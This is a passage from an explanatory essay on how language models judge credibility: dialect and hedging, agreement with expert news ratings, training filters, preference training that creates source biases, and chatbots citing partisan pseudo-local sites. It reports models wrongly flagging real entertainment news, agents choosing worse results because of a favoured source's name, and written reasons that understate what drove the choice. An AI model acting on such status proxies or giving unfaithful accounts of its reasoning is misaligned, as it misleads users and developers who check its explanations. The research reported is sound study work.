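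People also hedge to be polite, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that they do so more with someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. Suppose a junior employee hedges in 60 percent of correct reports and 70 percent of incorrect ones. A hedge now multiplies the odds that the report is correct by 0.86, so the listener's confidence should drop only from 80 to 77 percent. A model that applied the discount suited to the manager's hedges to both speakers would believe the junior employee too little, even though it treated the same words the same way.

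Dialect usually provides much less evidence than a hedge. Someone who grew up speaking African American English may use it for true and false reports alike, so the dialect has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds that a report is true unchanged. The evidence from spelling depends on the context. A misspelled message supposedly from a bank is suspect, because banks normally check their messages, but a misspelled report of chest pain is no less likely to be true.

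Many features of formal writing mainly signal class. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Reddit posts from communities about poverty and saving money with posts from communities about pastimes such as golf and sailing. The first group used more pronouns, verbs and adverbs, which makes writing less formal. The posts were almost equally easy to read, with average scores of 7.0 and 7.2 on a scale of US school grades. Using more pronouns does not make a report less likely to be true, but models associate such features with class. When a prompt gave a writer's status as lower or upper, all four models tested exaggerated the real difference in word length.

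### Testing whether models believe a dialect less

No published experiment seems to have given models the same factual report in two dialects and asked how likely it was to be true. Researchers could adapt the urn game of Arnold and colleagues, in which models judged a reporter's reliability. They would change the wording of the report instead of the description of the reporter. One reporter would say "this chip is red" and another "this chip red", since African American English can leave out "is".

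The original results are not enough to predict how models would judge a reporter who writes in a dialect, because the models' stated reasons for refusing to assess a reporter depended on the word used. In Spanish, they mentioned identity in 70 percent of refusals for "afrodescendiente" and in none for "negro". A dialect does not name a group, so it might not trigger these refusals, and the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found could then have more effect.

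A test could start with texts that differ by one word, but speakers of each dialect should also write longer reports of everyday events, and the researchers should know which reports are true. The model should first restate each report, to show that it has understood, and then give the probability that the report is true. Versions with extra spaces would show how much any unusual text changes the answer, and back-translation would catch changes in meaning. The same design would work for non-native English.

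The researchers could then give both reporters the same record of correct reports. If the model believed them equally, it had been using dialect as a substitute for missing information. If it still believed the dialect speaker less, even though it had restated both reports correctly, it would be counting the dialect itself against the speaker.

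## Whether the ranking is inherited from people, and how training could pass it on

The critics' third premise is that models inherited their ranking of sources from people. A similar ranking could also come from learning which sources are accurate, or from an accident of training. People disagree about which outlets to believe, so researchers have to compare models with particular groups of people.

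### Whose ratings the models match

Models agree much better with professional raters than with ordinary readers. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". NewsGuard's professional raters had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models correctly labeled 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labeled 32 percent of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent.

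Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with more than 90 percent of its high and low credibility ratings. They differed over sites with medium credibility, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of those unreliable.

Loru and colleagues also had 50 non-experts judge Italian news sites, following the same steps as agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. People and agents chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites both groups judged, the participants' verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. Gemini identified every unreliable site, but it also rejected 77 percent of the sites the participants trusted.

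Gemini and the participants both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini usually put transparency about ownership, one of NewsGuard's criteria, in its top three. The participants seldom chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. If Gemini inherited a ranking, it probably did not come from readers like these participants.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' assessments of 27 American and 20 German outlets with those of experts and the public, using Media Bias/Fact Check for the expert view and opinion surveys for the public's. The table shows rank correlations for credibility, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

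| Rater | US experts | US public | German experts | German public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.70 | – | 0.77 |

All three models were closer to the experts in both countries. In the United States, their ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' ratings and at −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans' ratings. The experts' ratings showed a similar divide, with correlations of 0.72 and −0.47.

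In the American comparison, the models may agree more with experts than with the public partly because the questions differed. Llama's ratings have a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' ratings, which have a correlation of 0.70 with the public's. If all three figures described the same ratings, Llama's correlation with the public would have to be at least 0.14, but it is 0.08. The models probably rated each outlet more than once, using the scale of whichever source the researchers were comparing them with. That scale was factual reporting for the experts and trustworthiness for the American public, and a model may order outlets differently on the two.

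### What models share with one another

Models also agree with each other in ways that expert ratings do not explain. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. For the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the correlation averaged 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and a combined set of expert ratings.

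If the models had nothing in common except what each shares with the experts, two models would correlate at about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. The correlation that remains after allowing for the experts is roughly

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.50^2}{1 - 0.50^2} = 0.72$$

Random errors by the experts are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because rating services largely agree with one another. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) reports this agreement. The models may instead have learned the same reputations from the same websites, or they may have the same gaps in their knowledge. Yang and Menczer did not collect ratings from the public, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

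The correlation of 0.50 is well below the 0.80 to 0.93 that Wenzel Neves and colleagues found. Their 47 outlets were familiar enough to appear in national surveys, whereas the longer list includes many obscure sites. For example, five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) found a similar pattern for 20 Bangladeshi outlets. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with those of local experts. But the experts were 32 people connected with journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29, so the lower correlation is weak evidence that the models were wrong.

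### Political sites and celebrity sites

Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models studied by Loru and colleagues wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training text, so models misjudge legitimate conservative journalism that shares some of the extremists' vocabulary. If so, the models learned an association that makes their ranking differ from the experts'.

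If right-leaning sites are more often unreliable, that difference in base rates could also contribute to the ranking, as could a similar difference between entertainment and hard news. Loru and colleagues sampled 40 sites from each political group, but equal samples would not remove any association the model had already learned.

The models also listed the words on each homepage that had led to their judgment. Common words for sites they judged unreliable included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often listed "local news" for sites they judged reliable.

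An early version of *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models. When GPT-4o mini called a site unreliable, "celebrity" was the third most common deciding word, after "trump" and "censorship". It was not in the top five for Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.1, and the discussion in the published article does not mention it.

This is weak support for Lai's claim that models distrust entertainment news. NewsGuard may also rate many celebrity sites unreliable, in which case GPT-4o mini was right about them. And the words are only the model's own account of its verdict. A better test would compare how often models reject celebrity sites and other sites, using only sites that NewsGuard rates reliable.

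### Why agreement with experts fits both explanations

A model could match the experts because it judges accuracy well. Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that it could also match them because the experts' ratings, or the reputations behind those ratings, were in its training text. GPT-oss-120b named Media Bias/Fact Check or the survey company AllSides in 1.8 percent of its explanations, though the prompt mentioned neither.

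Models can rate outlets from memory. Loru and colleagues scored models' ratings by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. When they gave the models only a site's address, without its homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77.

A model that judges a source from memory can still be using a proxy properly. It may have learned that a site has a track record of publishing many false stories, or only that people look down on the site. GPT-4o cited both kinds of reason for giving Reuters a perfect score, mentioning accurate reporting and adding that Reuters is "widely respected in the journalism community".

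Very high agreement can count against the accuracy explanation. Let $r_{MA}$ be the correlation between a model's ratings and the outlets' actual accuracy, and $r_{EA}$ the same figure for the experts. If the model and the experts have nothing in common except that both track accuracy, their agreement is

$$r_{ME} = r_{MA} \times r_{EA}$$

Since $r_{MA}$ cannot exceed 1, the agreement cannot exceed $r_{EA}$. Llama's agreement with the experts on German outlets was 0.93. If the experts' ratings track accuracy less closely than that, Llama and the experts must have something else in common, such as the same mistakes or the ratings themselves. The 0.93 is uncertain because it comes from only 20 outlets. None of these studies measured $r_{EA}$, which would require counting each outlet's true and false reports.

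A stronger test would use outlets whose reputation does not match their record for accuracy, such as a famous but careless newspaper. Outlets founded after a model's training ended would also help, since the model could not have memorized anyone's opinion of them.

### Training text and the filters that select it

The most obvious way for a model to learn human rankings is from the huge collection of text, mostly from the web, that developers first train it on. Articles that call one newspaper authoritative and another trashy could teach the model both reputations, even if nothing in the text showed whether either paper's stories were accurate.

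Developers also filter the text, and the filters favor some kinds of writing over others. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a filter that favored web pages resembling Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of that filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its quality scores did not correspond to how factual news sources were.

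That filter is no longer in use, but later ones also involve social choices. *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on web pages whose creators had described themselves, and found that some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, released in 2024, Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model score pages for educational value and trained a filter on those scores. A true story about a celebrity's wedding would presumably score low, which is reasonable when selecting educational text, but the score doesn't measure whether the story is true.

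Filtering out a kind of text gives a model fewer examples of it, but doesn't teach the model that the text is false. The model may end up less familiar with the style or the people involved. The filter may also remove evidence that would have corrected a bad reputation. If it removes most tabloid stories but keeps newspaper columns complaining about tabloids, the model will learn the complaints without most of the stories they could be checked against. These effects are plausible, but the filter studies measured which text survived, not what models trained on that text learned.

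### Learning which sources prove right

Training can also teach a model to trust a source because its statements agree with other things the model learns. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They trained models on statements about who made-up names referred to, each marked with one of two random strings. The training data also included questions about the same names, with answers that agreed with the statements marked with one string and contradicted those marked with the other.

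The researchers then trained the models on statements about new names, again with one string or the other but without any questions. Afterward, the models answered questions about the new names better when the statements had the string that had previously marked accurate ones, so they had learned to learn more from text with that marker. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

A real outlet's name could work the same way as the string. If its reports usually match other text in the training data, the model may learn more from the outlet's later reports. The name would then be a proxy based on a kind of track record, without anyone having ranked the outlets.

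But the model compares a source with the rest of its training text, and that text can repeat the same error many times. Suppose a tabloid correctly reports an affair that forty newspapers deny. The tabloid looks unreliable because it contradicts the majority. A ranking learned from agreement can therefore favor sources that repeat the usual account, even if the model never reads an opinion about any outlet's prestige. The experiment used random strings and artificial facts, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how much it contributes to the rankings of real outlets.

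### Rules that developers write

Developers can also tell a model how to treat sources. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment about what it reads, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool while being skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for evidence from reliable sources on factual questions. OpenAI also gives text on web pages no authority to instruct the model, but a model that ignores a page's instructions can still believe its factual claims.

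General instructions like these leave the model to work out which websites are unreliable. They help if the model has learned a sound ranking, but if it has learned a prejudice, following them means acting on that prejudice.

When Yang and Menczer added one line telling the models to identify as a Democrat or a Republican, the ratings shifted strongly toward outlets on that side. With no assigned role, the models' ratings were closest to those they gave as an Independent, and next closest to those they gave as a Democrat. All nine models leaned liberal by default, compared with the experts.

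A model's ability to imitate how a Republican rates news outlets is some of the better evidence that training passes on human rankings, because the model presumably learned something about Republicans' opinions from human writing. It seems to have learned several rankings, and the prompt affects which one it uses. This makes it harder to speak of a single inherited ranking, although most users get the default one.

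### Source preferences in live search

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model further on examples of better and worse answers. If a source's name often appears in the better answer, the model could learn to give that name more weight. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Source Preference in the Wild* after finding strong source preferences in live web searches.

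Twelve models worked as agents on 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and research papers. Each agent wrote a search query and received up to ten real results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. For a request for a budget hotel in Madrid, for instance, the results might come from Booking.com, Expedia and other sites. The agent could not open the pages, and it selected every result that it thought satisfied the request.

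To compare sources fairly, the researchers had another model check how well each result met the request, one requirement at a time, with web addresses and source names removed. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then paired results that met the same requirements but came from different sources. They showed each list in every rotation, so each result appeared once in every position.

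From these comparisons they estimated a rating $\beta_s$ for each source, with the average source at zero, and turned it into a preference score:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

Here $\nu$ allows for ties, in which the agent selects both results or neither. A score of 0.10 means that an agent is expected to select a source's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average source.

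All 12 agents favored some sources and avoided others in all three areas. For the four most common sources in each area, 110 of the 144 combinations of agent and source showed a significant preference. The median score was 15 points for favored sources and −18 for avoided ones. The agents largely agreed. On ten of those 12 sources, no agent favored the source while another avoided it. All 12 favored Walmart, but only two favored Target, a similar retailer. Ten favored Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

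The agents' source preferences could outweigh a visible difference in quality. Song and colleagues paired results so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and looked at cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a favored source and the better one from an avoided source, agents picked the worse result a median of 68 percent of the time across models and areas. The figure was 2 percent when the sources were swapped and 19 percent when both were neutral.

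These figures leave out the cases where the agent selected both results or neither, so they do not mean that agents choose wrongly in two-thirds of searches. The researchers also used the same runs to decide which sources were favored and to count the mistakes. If Booking.com's extracts are clearer or more detailed in ways the list of requirements misses, agents would select them more often, and the site would count as favored even if its name had no effect.

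Label swaps rule out that explanation for at least part of the preference. Song and colleagues took pairs of equally suitable results, one from a favored source and one from an avoided source, and swapped the source information without changing the titles or extracts. They showed agents each version in both orders. The table shows how much more often agents chose the same content when it had the favored source's label.

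| Area | Lowest of 12 agents | Median | Highest of 12 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | 19.2 points | 40.0 points | 64.7 points |
| Accommodation | 2.5 points | 11.5 points | 24.1 points |
| Research papers | 8.8 points | 13.8 points | 21.4 points |

If an agent always picks one of the two, a 40-point gap means it chooses the same content 70 percent of the time under the favored name and 30 percent under the other. The effect varied a lot between areas, and in accommodation it was too small to be significant for two Llama models.

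The researchers also hid the sources in the original search results and then restored them. This raised the scores of favored sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. Most of the change came from restoring the web address alone. The preferences were weaker but still present when the sources were hidden, so part of what looks like a preference for a source in ordinary search is a response to its content.

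### How preference training can create a ranking

To see how an agent could acquire such a preference, Song and colleagues trained three small models with Direct Preference Optimization. This method uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the training. The quantity falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The formula contains no information about why an answer was better, so anything that often accompanies the better answer can gain influence.

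The researchers invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto-Varnis and Temnuki-Dalnuki, and attached their names to real products. A product counted as better if it met the request better, whatever its shop. In one version of the training, the first shop's name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of 5,000 product pairs, and in the others, in 50 or 20 percent.

Afterward, the models chose between products that satisfied the request equally well. Those trained on the 80 percent version chose the first shop's product 70 to 75 percent of the time. Those trained on the 50 percent version chose it about half the time, and those trained on the 20 percent version chose it 25 to 29 percent of the time. Before training, the models had shown no preference.

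Nobody had ranked these shops, so the models could not have inherited their ranking from people. Guo and colleagues found a similar result in an artificial task, but the training with these shops rewarded the models only for choosing the better product.

The same process could also pass on a human ranking. If the people who compare answers prefer those that cite famous outlets, partly because the outlets are famous, training will reward the model for favoring famous names. The experiment did not test this, because which answer counted as better depended only on how well the products met the request.

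Training could also weaken a real preference. Before the experiment, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54 to 63 percent of equal pairs. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50 to 52 percent. When Amazon had the better product 80 percent of the time in training, they chose it in 78 to 83 percent, and in the reverse case they chose it in 18 to 25 percent.

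When agents are used outside the laboratory, their choices may become training data. An agent that favors Walmart will produce more examples of Walmart products being chosen, and a developer who trains on those choices without checking them could strengthen the preference. Song and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Proxy or criterion

Favoring a shop whose products were better 80 percent of the time can be sensible. When two products seem equal, the model may have missed a difference between them, and the shop's record is a reasonable tiebreaker. Song and colleagues found that in live search, too, sources whose results met requests well tended to have higher preference scores, so the rankings have some connection to performance.

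An agent should set aside a proxy when it can see that the other product is better. Suppose an agent correctly identifies the better of two products 90 percent of the time from their descriptions, and the one it judges worse comes from a shop that has had the better product in 80 percent of comparisons. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the odds are 9 to 4 in favor of the product that looks better, and the agent should choose the shop's product only if the shop's record is above 90 percent. The 68 percent figure from live search suggests that agents often give sources more weight than this, but to prove it we would need to know each source's record and how well each agent judges the results from their text.

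Missing information explains some of the preference. When the request specified a price and the listing did not give one, agents sometimes justified choosing a favored shop by saying it usually has low prices. The researchers added the same suitable price to both products. The last column below shows how much of the preference this removed, counting 50 percent as no preference.

| Model | Favored shop chosen, no price added | Favored shop chosen, same price added | Share of preference removed |
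|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75% |

Tulu seems to have used the shop's name largely as a proxy for price, and it mostly stopped relying on the name once the listing included the price, as it should with a proxy. Qwen's preference hardly changed. Qwen may have been treating the name as a criterion in itself, or using it to infer other things the listing left out, such as delivery times or the returns policy. The products' descriptions also differed, so the true neutral point may not be exactly 50 percent. Adding more of the missing details one at a time would show whether Qwen's preference ever goes away.

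### From shops to news

The shopping results apply only partly to credibility. A shopper can prefer a retailer for good reasons that are unrelated to whether its listing is true. An agent that favors Walmart may be guessing about service, while a model that favors a newspaper in a factual dispute is judging which claim is correct. The agents in this experiment chose what to show a user and were not asked whether the listings were true.

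The searches for research papers come closer. The requests specified a topic, and the site that hosts a paper is little guide to its topic, though it may indicate that the result is a paper at all. The label still shifted choices by 9 to 21 points. But the agents were judging relevance, and an agent can consider a paper relevant without accepting its findings.

The effect of missing information probably carries over to news, and it may be stronger there, because a news story rarely contains the evidence that would settle whether it is true, whereas a shop can print the price in the listing. A text-only model judging a report about an actor's divorce lacks that evidence, so like the agent without the price, it has a reason to rely on what it associates with the source. Trusted verification would remove that reason, as it did for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but readers seldom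 have it. The source may therefore matter most when a reader is least likely to notice that it was wrong.

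## What follows for deploying credibility systems

Language models already affect which news and research people see. In February 2026, 13 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to get news, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

Ratings can help these users judge a chatbot's sources. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100. The chatbots do not display these scores, and the extension costs $4.95 a month, so most users will not see them. The scores also appear only after the model has written its answer, so they cannot change which sources it used.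 In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that applies the ratings earlier, by answering only from 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard's journalists have vetted.

Models also take part in peer review. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that models may have substantially modified up to 17 percent of the sentences in reviews at top computer-science conferences. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, 27 percent of reviewers who received feedback from a model revised their reviews. People still decided which papers to accept, but Howell and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted reviews raise the scores and acceptance odds of borderline papers.

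In content moderation, a model can screen articles before any person sees them. Lai designed the text-only experiment to approximate this use, so its error rates are a rough guide to how often such screening might misjudge an article.

### What the error rates mean at scale

If a platform used DeepSeek-V3.2 to screen 100,000 real entertainment articles and 100,000 real hard-news articles, it would wrongly flag about 17,500 and 7,400 of them, respectively, at the rates Lai measured. GPT-5.2 would wrongly flag about 20,900 and 12,100, and Claude Opus 4.6 only about 1,500 and 1,300.

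Switching from DeepSeek to Claude would therefore prevent about 16,000 wrong flags on entertainment, a bigger reduction than any prompt change achieved in Lai's tests. But Lai did not report how many fakes Claude missed.

Overall accuracy does not show the gap between genres. DeepSeek would be right about 87.6 percent of the 200,000 real articles, but so would a system that wrongly flagged 12,450 articles in each genre and so had no gap. If only 5 percent of the articles were entertainment, DeepSeek's accuracy on real articles would rise to 92.1 percent, but it would still flag 17.5 percent of the real entertainment stories.

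Accuracy can be misleading even within one genre. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 entertainment articles are fake. DeepSeek caught 51.3 percent of the fakes in Lai's test. At the rates in that test, it would flag 5,130 of the fake articles and 15,750 of the 90,000 real ones, so about three in four flagged articles would be real. Its accuracy would be 79 percent, lower than the 90 percent for a program that called every article real and caught no fakes.

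### Telling models to ignore status

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Lai tried four additions: a reminder that celebrity events are often verifiable through public records and official statements, an instruction to identify the specific claims and assess only those, a combination of the two, and the role of a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism.

The expert role worked best for DeepSeek. With it, DeepSeek cleared 77 of the 155 real entertainment articles it had flagged twice under the original prompt. It still caught fakes about as often, detecting 53.9 percent of fake entertainment articles with the expert prompt and 51.3 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain.

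The expert prompt may have caused fewer than 77 corrections. DeepSeek's verdicts change between runs, so running the original prompt a third time would probably have cleared some of the 155 too. Lai did not include that control or test the expert prompt on hard news. Even if the expert prompt halved the false alarms in both genres, DeepSeek would still flag real entertainment news more than twice as often as real hard news.

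None of the additions helped GPT-5.2 overall. Lai tested them on 44 real articles, 33 of which GPT-5.2 flagged under the original prompt. The last column is calculated from Lai's counts.

| Addition to the prompt | Flags cleared | New flags | Total flagged, of 44 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 33 |
| Reminder that celebrity news is verifiable | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| Assess only the specific claims | 0 | 3 | 36 |
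| Both of these | 1 | 7 | 39 |
| Entertainment fact-checker role | 3 | 7 | 37 |

The sample is small, and the 11 articles that passed at first may have been borderline cases. But a developer who had seen only the DeepSeek result might have given GPT-5.2 the expert prompt and made it slightly worse.

Jinadu and colleagues tested two instructions on models that recommended research papers. The mild instruction was to consider only technical contribution and disregard author fame, institutional prestige, h-indexes and citation counts. The strong instruction was to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract. The table shows how often the models mentioned authority in their reasons, and how often their recommendations changed when the researchers swapped the papers' records.

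| Instruction | Reasons mentioning authority | Recommendations changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of authority by three-quarters but changed recommendations by less than a third. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because an instruction about prestige can't prevent random changes. When the researchers inflated the records of middle-ranking papers instead, 21.8 percent of recommendations changed with the neutral instruction and 21.0 percent with the strong one. If all of those changes were random, the strong instruction reduced the effect of the swap from 22.4 percentage points to 10.4, which is slightly more than half but still less than the drop in mentions.

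A developer who checked only the models' written reasons would therefore overestimate how well the instruction had worked. Users would also find fewer clues in those reasons to the influence that remained.

The mild instruction seems to have backfired on the three most capable models. The share of recommendations that changed when records were swapped was higher than under the neutral instruction, by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases was statistically significant alone, but the pooled increase of 3.9 points was (p = 0.02). The list of things to ignore, as the paper quotes it, leaves out the venue, which had the most weight in the researchers' pilot. Models that ignored the other signals may have relied more on the venue. Under the strong instruction, swapping records changed fewer recommendations in all eight models.

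Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between news articles and told them not to favor any source. The instruction had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. A more specific instruction worked better when models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent when told to focus on price.

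Song and colleagues found a similar contrast when five models chose between a favored shop and one they usually avoided. Telling the models that a shop's web address had no relation to the price changed the favored shop's share of choices by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap lowered that share by 7.4 to 22.5 points.

That second instruction offsets one preconception with another. The equivalent for news would be telling a model that a tabloid is usually right, whether or not it is. A developer who knows the tabloid's actual record could give the model that record instead.

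These results suggest that models respond better to being told what to use than what to ignore, although GPT-5.2 did no better when Lai told it to assess specific claims. Developers therefore need to test the exact wording on the model they plan to use, and to measure the model's choices rather than its explanations.

### The cost of ignoring sources

A system that ignored sources altogether would be easier to fool. In September 2026, *POLITICO* published an audit by NewsGuard analysts of how chatbots handle partisan websites that look like local newspapers. The analysts gave seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. According to Novaknown, 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer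 itself.

Each chatbot gave 24 answers. The number citing these sites ranged from 7 (29.2 percent) for Grok to 17 (70.8 percent) for ChatGPT. With so few answers, the smaller differences between the other chatbots mean little.

The audit measured citations, not errors, and a partisan site can describe a candidate's position accurately. NewsGuard picked the sites that the questions involved, so the figure for election questions in general is probably lower. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells ratings that address this problem. Even so, readers who mistake campaign material for independent reporting may trust it too much, because they won't suspect that it leaves out anything unflattering.

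An NPR investigation found similar sites a month later. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon described itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but Huo found that all 16 of its stories were about McCann. According to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), ChatGPT cited the Beacon or a related site in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which shows that AI search can avoid this problem.

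The sites were imitating a respected kind of source, and some models may reward that imitation, so these cases don't show that chatbots should defer more to status. When Loru and colleagues asked models which words had led them to judge a site reliable, two of the models often listed "local news". Anyone can copy the name and look of a local newspaper. The Beacon's publishing record exposed the imitation, and a system could have found that record by opening the site's other stories.

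Names can be especially confusing when a real outlet and a partisan one sound alike. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet in Alaska, identified the organizations behind two partisan sites. One was called The Alaska Independent, and the Juneau Independent had to tell readers that it was not connected to that site.

Chatbots did better with foreign propaganda. In July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each story. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to start with a correct reply or challenge the question's premise, analyze the claim or its sources accurately, and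 reach the right conclusion.

NewsGuard reports a similar failure rate in its regular audits, in which leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79 percent of the time. Those audits include prompts written from the point of view of a malicious user. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that these prompts are meant to test models where the stakes are highest. The figure therefore does not estimate the failure rate for ordinary questions. Google made the same objection to NPR's test and added that some answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

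NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, this time counting as failures only cases in which nothing challenged the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results did, so a chatbot can retrieve propaganda without repeating it.

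Some chatbots made good use of information about a source. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media instead of audited data. But a respected name misled Meta AI. It attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, after pro-Russian websites spread a video impersonating the magazine.

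Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the failures, but there may also have been little reliable reporting on those topics. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

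### Hiding names and finding evidence

If a task doesn't require a name, removing it is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding for AI-assisted peer review. Software can delete the authors' names and affiliations before the model receives a paper, and anyone can check that they are gone.

A paper's text may still identify its authors, as six of the ten papers in the experiment did at first, because the work had already circulated as preprints or in news coverage. A conference could ask the model to guess who wrote each submission, treat a correct guess as a sign that blinding had failed, and send that paper only to human reviewers.

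Hiding names in web search would remove information that readers need. Without the outlet's name and address, an article from the Kalamazoo Beacon could pass for an ordinary report on McCann's policies. Hiding names would also leave genre and dialect in place.

A developer could instead split the task into two steps. One would judge the content with the source hidden, and the other would look up who owns the source and how often it has been right. The system would then combine the results using a published rule. Suppose the content alone suggests a 60 percent chance that a story is true, and the outlet is right 80 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the content's odds of 1.5 by the outlet's odds of 4, which raises the chance to 86 percent. If the outlet's accuracy is unknown, the system could leave the estimate at 60 percent.

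This calculation assumes that the content score does not already reflect the outlet's accuracy, an assumption that holds only roughly for a well-edited newspaper. But the rule would limit how much weight an outlet's name could carry, and an outlet could challenge the figure the system used. None of the prompting experiments tested this arrangement.

When a model cannot judge a story from its text, the most direct remedy is to search for evidence. But the sources a model cites may not support its answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

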